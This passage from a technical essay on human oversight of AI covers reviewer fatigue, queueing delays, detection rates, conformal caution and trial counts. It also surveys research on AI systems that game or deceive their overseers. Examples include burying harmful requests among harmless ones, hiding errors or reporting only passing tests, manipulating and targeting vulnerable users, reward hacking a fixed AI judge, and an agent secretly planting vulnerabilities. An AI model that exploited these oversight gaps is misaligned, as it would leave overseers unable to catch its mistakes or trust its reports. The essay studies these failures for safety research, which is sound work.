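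Turan credits the idea to earlier research on learning to defer, in which a classifier learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a human expert. Most of that research assumes the expert's error rate never changes. By Turan's account, a method called FALCON replaced this assumption with fatigue curves based on psychology. Another, DeCCaF, kept each expert's error rate fixed but limited how many cases they could take and weighted mistakes by their severity. Anyone who wants a harmful request approved can exploit an expert's fatigue by burying the request among harmless ones.

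If the miss rate rises with the number of requests, a safety proof can limit that number. The shutdown bound needs a miss rate η that holds at every observation. In Turan's model with capacity 25, η is 0 if the system stops after 25 requests and 0.8 if it runs past the 65th.

### Waiting for a decision

Even a tireless reviewer has limited time. Suppose they need two minutes per request on average and can therefore handle 30 an hour. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, review times vary randomly around their average, and the reviewer takes requests in order. If a requests arrive per hour, the average time from request to decision is

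60/(30 − a) minutes.

The average time from a request's arrival to the human corrector's decision is 4 minutes at 15 requests an hour, 20 minutes at 27, and an hour at 29. At 30 or more, the queue grows without limit.

The average again doesn't show how often decisions take much longer. In this model, the chance that a decision takes more than t hours is e^(−(30 − a)t). At 27 requests an hour, 5% of decisions take more than an hour, and at 29 an hour, 37% do. If the agent goes ahead after 30 minutes without a reply, and late requests stay in the queue, then 22% of actions go ahead without review at 27 requests an hour and 61% at 29. A proof has to count each harmful action among these as a miss, however good the reviewer is. If the agent instead drops the action after 30 minutes, each harmless action it drops counts as a false alarm.

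Two reviewers with separate queues, each receiving 27 requests an hour, complete a request an average of 20 minutes after it arrives. Sharing one queue reduces this to about 10.5 minutes. Requests from AI agents probably come in bursts, though, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts.

The reviewer can also shorten the queue by hurrying. At 29 requests an hour, spending 90 seconds on each request instead of two minutes cuts the average wait for a decision from an hour to five and a half minutes. The reviewer therefore has a strong incentive to hurry, which probably makes them less reliable. This means a designer can't choose the delay and the error rate separately.

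### How often people catch mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

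Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which results were available and missed the other 43 (61%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the earlier shutdown example, raising the miss rate from 2% to 61% increases the shortfall from 1 to about 30.

Participants went beyond the compulsory checks of the code in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of these they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

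Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases. They recognised the defect in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. Two more fixes were made in other ways. In the terms of the interactive-proof theorem, the checks people chose failed to expose the defect about half the time, but people read a revealing result correctly 86% of the time, so prescribing the right checks would probably help more than telling people to pay attention.

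Fix rates also varied widely around the average. Participants fixed the defect 75% of the time in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The relevant miss rate for the shutdown bound is therefore at least 92%, the rate in the hardest task.

Recent failures also seemed to affect how often participants fixed defects. When a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since only six people had the second order. But success also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. Turan's curve can't produce a rise, because it depends only on the number of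 requests. If reminders of failure keep people alert, overseers of more reliable agents may be less alert, because they see fewer failures. However, one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes, and people may check more carefully when mistakes have real consequences.

Judges of AI debates also make many mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, reports 507 human judgments about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about their topic. In the basic condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three short turns each. Reading the debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. These percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and with a group that small, the true accuracy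 after a debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%.

Votes weighted by confidence did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. If judges who are each right 57.6% of the time made independent errors, a simple majority vote would need more than 110 of them to be right 95% of the time.

Confidence was more useful here than in the coding study. In the basic and group-discussion conditions combined, 61.3% of judgments after debate were right. Keeping only those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised this to 75%, but discarded nearly three quarters of the judgments.

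These figures don't transfer directly to the debate theorems, where the judge settles one small step instead of a whole argument. The mix of true and false starting beliefs was also artificial. Even so, the judges' error rate was far above 1%, and in one of the debate protocols a 1% error rate left an honest model only a 5% chance of winning every run.

### Approval without review

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* attributes an earlier figure of 93% to Anthropic.

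An approval rate doesn't measure how often a reviewer is wrong. If 3% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, but so does a reviewer who refuses 3% at random. Approval can also be a poor measure of attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

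To measure errors, testers need requests they know to be dangerous. The software blog Hyrax describes such a test by Anthropic, in which people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and an automated classifier stopped 937 (89%). The share that people stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

This supports the downward slope in Turan's model but not its starting point. Turan's simulated reviewer catches everything when fresh and 20% when exhausted, so even when exhausted it does better than the fresh testers did. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default, so its choice of commands deserves scrutiny. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans. People who approve nearly every command may therefore still read a plan carefully,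 and designers could put the important decisions in the plan.

Over months, a loss of skill may matter more than fatigue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence that people who delegate work to automated systems get less practice at the skills they need to supervise those systems. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue, and preserving their skills in the underlying task. They also warn of a feedback loop in which careless oversight becomes training data for later systems. This is a position paper and doesn't estimate an error rate, but it gives a reason to expect that reviewers' reliability measured today will overstate their reliability later.

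A reviewer can also spend a long time on a case and still defer to the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect contrary evidence. In the main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. They saw an answer from GPT-4, knew that its answers were usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes checking the answer online.

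Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. They answered 74% of questions correctly, or 73% when GPT-4 also suggested what to research, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone. The suggestions were only moderately good, since experts thought 39% of those given with wrong answers would lead a layperson toward the right one.

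Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time is also right 75% of the time. If the model's accuracy rises to 99%, so does theirs, but they still catch no errors. Overall accuracy can therefore be high without any oversight, so a proof about catching errors must use the person's success rate on the model's wrong answers alone.

### Hit rates and false-alarm rates

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. The theory describes a person by their false-alarm rate F and their hit rate H, which is one minus the miss rate.

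In the standard model, each action gives the person an impression of danger. These impressions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for harmless actions and on a higher number d′ for harmful ones. The person blocks an action if the impression exceeds some threshold. The two rates then determine d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A person who can't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones has a d′ of 0.

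In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. This gives a hit rate H of 0.596 and a false-alarm rate F of 0.059, so d′ is 0.24 + 1.56, or about 1.8.

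The two error rates can now go into a theorem together. In the first off-switch example, acting without asking is worth 4, and waiting is worth 8(1 − F) − 4(1 − H). Someone with a d′ of 1.8 can lower one rate only by raising the other:

| Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6% | 5.9 |
| 5% | 44% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 70% | 2.4 |

If the overseers' managers insist on a miss rate of 1%, waiting becomes worth less to the agent in that game than acting, so it bypasses the overseers. The only way to reduce both misses and false alarms is to increase d′, for example by giving the overseers better information.

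These numbers depend on the shape of the two distributions, which researchers can't check from a single pair of rates. They would have to move the threshold, for example by changing the penalties for each mistake, and measure the rates again. The numbers also depend on what counts as a mistake. One of Yan's seven excessive actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 participants allowed it, perhaps because they were happy for the assistant to make it. Excluding that action raises the share of excessive actions they blocked from 60% to 68%.

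The theory also offers an explanation for low catch rates that doesn't involve fatigue. Let b be the share of actions that are harmful, and suppose a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold that minimises the total harm from mistakes is

d′/2 + ln((1 − b)/(bk))/d′.

If one action in a thousand is harmful and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a person with a d′ of 1.8 should set the threshold at about 2.6. They then catch fewer than a quarter of the harmful actions, even though they are fully alert and using the best threshold for these conditions. A hit rate from a test in which 7 of 18 actions are excessive may therefore be much too high an estimate for a system that rarely does anything wrong.

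Researchers can separate the two explanations by measuring false alarms as well. d′ falls if people are tired, but stays the same if they have only become more willing to approve, in which case misses rise and false alarms fall. The reported drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test could come from either, because Hyrax gives no false-alarm rates.

Another group in Yan's study shows that fewer requests don't always lead to more careful decisions. These 35 people first wrote standing rules, such as whether the assistant could spend money, and then decided only the cases their rules left open. They received 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 in the group that decided every case, but the share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. When an excessive action did reach them, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group. Yan cautions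 that each participant's own rules determined which prompts they saw. Eighteen decisions are also probably too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't contradict the fatigue models.

### Adjusting caution after each mistake

Conformal methods adjust a system's caution as errors come in, so that the average error rate stays near a chosen target, without assuming an error rate in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies this approach to an agent that chooses among several actions, including a safe default such as doing nothing.

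A group of overseers scores each action. The penalty Δ for an action is the total amount by which their scores for it differ from their scores for the default. The agent picks the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is its own estimate of the action's value and λ is the current level of caution. After each action, the system updates λ:

new λ = λ + s(x − α).

Here x is the loss the action caused, between 0 and 1, α is the target average loss, and s is the step size. A loss of 1 raises λ by s(1 − α), and a loss of 0 lowers it by sα.

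The proof assumes that the default never causes a loss and that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default. There is then a level λ_max at which the agent always chooses the default.

1. Above λ_max there are no losses, so λ can only fall. It therefore never exceeds λ_max + s.
2. After n actions, the updates have changed λ by s × (total loss − αn) in all.
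3. Since λ started at λ_0 and can't have passed λ_max + s, the total loss is at most αn + (λ_max − λ_0)/s + 1.

Dividing by n gives

average loss ≤ α + ((λ_max − λ_0)/s + 1)/n.

With α = 5%, λ_0 = 0, λ_max = 3 and s = 0.3, the bound is 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chooses.

This method is useful with unreliable overseers because nobody has to know how good they are. If their scores barely distinguish harmful actions from the default, λ rises until the agent is cautious enough, but this caution makes the agent less useful. In a test on 300 programming problems, a coding agent had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability about half the time, and ten calls to a smaller language model acted as overseers. With a 5% target, the system released a vulnerable patch in 5.0% of cases. It solved only 14.3% of the problems,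 compared with 29% without oversight and 12% if it always chose the default.

The controller needs to know the losses, and in practice a person often has to report them. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in these reports do little damage if they average to zero, but missed losses always make the reported rate too low. Suppose the person overlooks a fraction m of all losses, whatever the action. The controller keeps the *reported* rate at α, so the true rate can settle at α/(1 − m). With a 5% target, the 61% miss rate from the coding study gives a true rate of about 13%, and the 86% miss rate from Anthropic's test gives 37%.

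Late reports matter less in the long run. If each loss is reported within D further actions, the bound after n actions increases by D/n. A delay of 500 actions adds five percentage points to the bound after 10,000 actions and half a point after 100,000.

The method also needs losses to learn from, and its guarantee covers only their average, so one catastrophe in 10,000 actions is well within a target of 5%. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare disasters and recommend monitoring those separately.

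### How many trials a guarantee needs

For rare disasters, designers may want to establish a low error rate before they rely on a person. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Zero errors in n trials therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, any error rate above about 3/n.

To certify an error rate of 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error. A single error raises the requirement to about 4,700. The coding study had 71 hidden defects, and with that many error-free trials, testers could claim only that the error rate is below about 4%.

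With η = 3/n in the shutdown bound, the number of trials needed is proportional to the largest expected loss from a miss. In the earlier example, keeping the shortfall at 1 takes 150,000 error-free trials when that loss is a million, but only 150 when it is 1,000. The conclusion then holds with the same 95% confidence as the measurement.

Trials must come from the same distribution as the cases in deployment, and only harmful cases count toward a miss rate. If one request in a thousand is harmful, collecting 3,000 harmful cases takes about three million requests. Reviewing them at 30 an hour takes 100,000 hours, and someone would still need another way to find out which requests were harmful. Planting harmful requests so that they make up one in every hundred cuts the review to 10,000 hours. But planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, and making harm more common can make reviewers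 more suspicious.

Independent trials are just as hard to arrange. Suppose 30 reviewers complete 100 trials each without an error. If the trials are independent, these 3,000 results support an error rate of at most about 0.1%. If some reviewers always miss a particular kind of harm and others never do, the relevant sample size is 30, and up to about 10% of all reviewers could be people who always miss it. Trials with fresh reviewers also don't measure how reliable the same people are after fifty prompts, so testers have to run separate trials at the heaviest workload they intend to allow.

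## When the system influences the person who corrects it

After thousands of error-free trials at full workload, developers know how reliable a reviewer is with one particular system. If they then train the system further and reward it for winning approval, the reviewer's error rate can rise even though the reviewer is as careful as before.

Noise has a fixed rate, but under influence the error rate depends on the system's policy π. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) makes this explicit by defining the evaluation error of a policy as

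Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

J(π) is the policy's true expected value, and J_obs(π) is the value it appears to have to an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. The evaluator ranks policies correctly if the difference between the two, Δ, is the same for every policy, but can misrank them if Δ varies. For example, if one policy has a true value of 10 and an apparent value of 11, and another has a true value of 7 and an apparent value of 12, training that maximises apparent value picks the second, even though its true value is lower.

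The shutdown bound has the same problem, because its miss rate η has to hold for the policy the agent ends up with. A measured rate of 2% does not support the bound if further training leads to a policy under which the same person misses 40%.

### From the agent's action to the human's request

In Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, how the chatbot conducts the conversation affects whether the user asks to stop. The request affects whether the chatbot ends the conversation or, say, opens a new chat window, and that determines how well off the user is.

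A chatbot that earns reward for long conversations can gain by breaking this path, either by ignoring the request, which obedience rules out, or by making the request less likely. A tired user may also forget to ask, which breaks the path at the request too, but the chatbot's behaviour doesn't affect how often that happens.

### Agents with no reason to influence the request

Carey and Everitt show that under utility indifference, which compensates the agent for shutdown, the agent's first decision maximises the task reward as if no shutdown request could arrive. Causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016, instead maximises

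E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)],

where R_N rewards the task and R_S rewards shutting down. Because the calculation imposes each request from outside, the agent's own behaviour can't make either one more likely. The agent prepares for both. It therefore avoids building sub-agents that would ignore a shutdown command, which a utility-indifferent agent may build because it plans as if no command will come.

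Carey and Everitt's Proposition 16 gives conditions under which utility indifference produces an agent that obeys the requests that actually arise, is cautious and leaves the human vigilant. Proposition 17 does the same for causal indifference and extends obedience to requests that this human would never make. In both proofs, the agent obeys because the penalty for ignoring a request is large enough. Both propositions assume, rather than prove, that an indifferent agent leaves the human vigilant. Carey and Everitt call this a bridging assumption.

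The assumption can fail because an agent can influence someone without having any incentive to. Suppose a chatbot is rewarded for how much users type, and flattery makes them type more but also makes them less likely to notice that they would rather stop. An indifferent chatbot flatters users to get them to type more and ignores the other effect. Carey and Everitt give a similar formal counterexample, in which manipulation raises the task reward even when the user's shutdown request is held fixed. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the user and then obey whatever the user says. The user sometimes fails to request a shutdown they need, and their expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than shutting down.

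Indifference also removes the incentive to help. If the chatbot predicts that the user will misjudge the situation, its objective gives no credit for a warning, because the warning would only change the request.

An agent in an assistance game does take the request into account, because it carries information about what the human wants. But the agent may still manipulate the human and rely on its ability to correct for the effect. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, a human wants one of three options, and manipulation can shift their report by one place. An agent that expects this shift manipulates the human and then shifts the report back. If the human is immune to the manipulation, the agent picks the wrong option every time, and expected utility is −2/3. An agent that leaves the human alone and follows the report gets an expected utility of 2/3 whether or not the human is immune.

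### True statements and missing ones

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead rewards an agent for sending only true messages. But an agent that runs 20 tests on its code and sees three fail can still earn this reward by reporting only the 17 that passed.

Requiring the agent to disclose everything would close this gap, but it can conflict with the human's own interests. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that has exactly the human's goals. They define an action as interfering with observation if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human strictly more information. They prove that the assistant sometimes has to interfere, for example when choosing what to hide or show is its only way to signal something more important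 that it knows.

A helpful assistant may also withhold information because the human makes errors. A Boltzmann human errs more often when two options are close in value. Suppose β is 1 and option A is better than option B by either 1 or 19, with equal probability. If the human knows only the average difference of 10, they choose A almost every time. If the assistant reveals that the difference is 1, they choose B 27% of the time. Knowing the difference can't improve the decision, because A is better either way, so a helpful assistant withholds it.

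Emmons and colleagues show that when an assistant withholds information, a human who knows its policy can still form calibrated beliefs, though less certain ones. If an agent reports only passing tests, a reviewer who knows this will learn little from 17 passes, but one who thinks it reports every test will be overconfident. The damage from selective disclosure, like vigilance, therefore depends on whether the overseer knows the agent's policy.

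### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare samples of a system's behaviour, and developers train the system to produce what they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when those people see only part of the behaviour. In the paper's model, the evaluator forms a belief about what happened and judges the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF then maximises J_obs, the average value as the evaluator judges it, instead of J, the average true value.

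They describe two ways this goes wrong. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a policy, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better to the evaluator and has a higher E⁺. It shows *overjustification* if it is actually worth less and has a lower E⁻. For example, a student might spend a whole meeting proving that last week's work was good and leave no time to plan the next steps.

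Their theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Suppose the best-looking policy isn't truly best, and the truly best one isn't best-looking. Then the best-looking policy must show at least one of the two failures. The reasoning is short:

1. For any policy, J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.
2. The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs than the truly best one and a lower J, so the left-hand side is larger for it.
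3. Its E⁺ must therefore be higher or its E⁻ lower. The first is deceptive inflation and the second is overjustification.

In simulated examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. An overly trusting evaluator rewards the agent for hiding errors, while an overly suspicious one rewards wasteful ways of looking good. The gap between J_obs and J disappears if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, but such an evaluator could judge the policy without observing it.

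Developers could try to correct for what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues prove that even with a perfect model of those beliefs and unlimited feedback, the evaluator's values can remain ambiguous. If the evaluator can't distinguish two kinds of success and thinks them equally likely, the values 10 and 10 produce the same feedback as 0 and 20. A system that learns the second pair will pursue whichever kind it thinks is worth 20. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, training with the correct belief model found the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. When no ambiguity remains, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the learned values.

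People don't form beliefs about every detail of a long computation, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model beliefs about higher-level features. In an older experiment, evaluators approved of a simulated robot hand that was only in front of a ball because they thought it had grasped the ball. Developers who know about this mistaken belief can treat the approval as evidence that people value grasping. Lang and Forré show that developers can use a more flexible model instead of the person's exact belief model, if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from a large AI model, but haven't tested this.

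### When the system changes what people want

Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator's values stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, the system's actions can change a person's cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same event can have different values under different θ.

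In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100, but exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. Over three steps the ratings add up to 100, so a system that maximises the total of Bob's ratings at each step will influence him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a class of simple worlds with two possible reward functions. If influence leads to a higher long-run average reward than any policy without it, influence is optimal when the system plans far enough ahead.

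Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't solve the problem, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement now and erodes trust later, so only a system that plans ahead has a reason to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and each either rewards undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be useful. Using Bob's initial values protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories, but if he starts out as a believer, the system will work to keep him one. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of Bob considers it at least as good as a system that does nothing, and in this example only doing nothing meets that condition.

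Changes in a person's values also affect what a shutdown theorem means. Bob is better off by his new values if the system continues, so he counts as vigilant when he leaves it running. The theorem guarantees him non-negative utility, but someone has to decide whether to measure that utility by his old values or his new ones.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a policy may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. Such limits would have to distinguish between kinds of influence, because an honest warning to an overseer works by changing their beliefs.

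In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This makes the problem hard to find by testing, because a random sample of 100 users from such a population has a 13% chance of including no vulnerable ones.

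### How selection makes rare errors common

Training can raise a reviewer's error rate by finding flawed answers the reviewer would already approve, without changing the reviewer or hiding anything. Suppose a system can produce 500 flawed answers, and the reviewer has an independent 1% chance of approving each one. The chance that the reviewer would approve at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

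If the errors aren't independent, the chance is still at most 500 times the error rate. To keep it below 1%, the error rate must be at most 0.002%, which would again take about 150,000 error-free trials to establish.

The harm this does depends on how easily the system finds correct answers. Suppose the reviewer approves every correct answer and 1% of flawed ones, and training removes every answer they would reject while keeping the others in proportion. If the system was right 70% of the time before training, 0.4% of its answers are flawed afterwards. If the task is so hard that the system was right 0.1% of the time, 91% are. In both cases the reviewer's miss rate rises from 1% to 100%, because the reviewer approves every flawed answer that remains.

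In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed something similar with an AI judge in place of a person. They trained a language model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. They never updated the judge, and used the true answers only to evaluate the model and the judge. As training continued, the model's reward rose while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less related to whether the answers were correct.

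The researchers then added a critic, played by the same model, that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer. In early experiments the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues conclude that players trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Limiting critiques to 150 words largely prevented this. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines. For tasks without known answers, it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers didn't have to guess when to stop training.

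The word limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error in full. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the *true* verdict, the critic learned only slowly, although it could learn to recognise correct answers itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that a critic helps only if it classifies answers better than the judge and the judge verifies the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

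The debate theorems contain no word limit, and they define the right answer in terms of the judge's own responses. A safety argument based on debate would need evidence that the judge stays accurate when judging the trained debaters, under whatever restrictions the developers use.

### Assuming the worst about the human

A theorem that held for every possible human would cover any amount of influence. But one possible human approves everything, and with that overseer the system behaves as if it had no supervision. If V(π, h) is the expected outcome of policy π with human h, then

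min over all h of V(π, h) ≤ V(π, approves everything) = V(π, no supervision).

So a guarantee that holds for arbitrary humans can't be stronger than the guarantee for the unsupervised system. It may be weaker, because the human might stop every useful action or, if able to change the system's goal, replace a good goal with a harmful one. The F-16 filter works for any permitted pilot commands, but there the software guards against danger from the pilot.

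A useful adversarial model therefore has to restrict how the human can behave. One such model is the bounded adversary in the debate proposal, where a debater may rewrite a limited share of the judge's answers. The bound c on reliable checking is a similar restriction. These limits protect against influence only if they hold for every policy the system might adopt.

Suppose five people review each action and at most two of them can be wrong about any one case. The majority is then always right, even if an adversary chooses which two fail and when. This guarantee is stronger than one based on an average error rate, but the limit of two is hard to justify if all five read the same persuasive explanation from the system. The limit is more plausible if they see different evidence.

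### A safety game with bounded predictions

*Human-AI Safety*, by Bajcsy and Fisac, models a restricted worst case as a game. The AI system's internal state z represents its information about the world and the person. For each z, a *predictive action bound* lists everything the person might do next. Designers can include every possible action or leave out some, such as knowingly harmful ones. A virtual adversary picks the worst action on the list at every step.

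Let ℓ(z) be a safety margin that is negative when the system may have failed the person in some critical way. Ignoring uncertainty about what the system will observe next, the value of a state is

V(z) = max over AI actions, min over listed human actions, of min{ℓ(z), V(z′)},

where z′ is the next state. If V(z) is at least zero, the system has a strategy that avoids failure whatever the person does within the bound. Designers can use this strategy as the fallback in a safety filter.

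Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help heating food. If the chatbot says to take a bowl, the worst case is that the child microwaves a metal one and starts a fire. If it says to take a microwave-safe bowl, the worst case is harmless, provided the list excludes a child who ignores the instruction. If the list includes that child, no wording is safe and the theorem gives no guarantee.

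The game can represent influence because the person's internal state changes in response to the system's actions. The system has to consider how what it says now could affect the actions the person might take later. It also ignores how likely each of those actions is. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that this makes the predictions harder to exploit for manipulation.

Every action added to the list makes the guarantee cover more people but leaves the system less freedom. Takeover times for automated cars show how quickly that freedom can shrink. In the earlier example with 120 m of clear road, the car could travel at up to 59 km/h if the driver needed 6 seconds to take over. If the designer allows 20 seconds, about the slowest average in the studies that Liang and colleagues review, the limit falls to 21 km/h. If the list includes a driver who never responds, the car can't rely on the driver at any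 speed.

Designers can make the system less conservative by learning the list from data, but then they have to allow for the person taking an action that the list omits. If the chance of this is 0.1% at each step, the chance of it happening at least once in 1,000 steps could be as high as 100%. Reducing that chance to at most 1% requires lists that omit the person's actual choice no more than once in 100,000 steps, and these lists will usually be longer. Bajcsy and Fisac accept that learned models will probably allow only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and that rare but dramatic failures will remain possible.

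The theorem also guarantees only that the system never enters a state that it *recognises* as a possible failure. The theorem can therefore hold even if a chatbot harms someone without detecting it.

Influence can also make a learned list wrong, because the data show how people responded to earlier systems, and a new policy may provoke responses that nobody recorded. Designers would have to collect data again with the new policy, and again whenever further training changes how the system behaves toward people.
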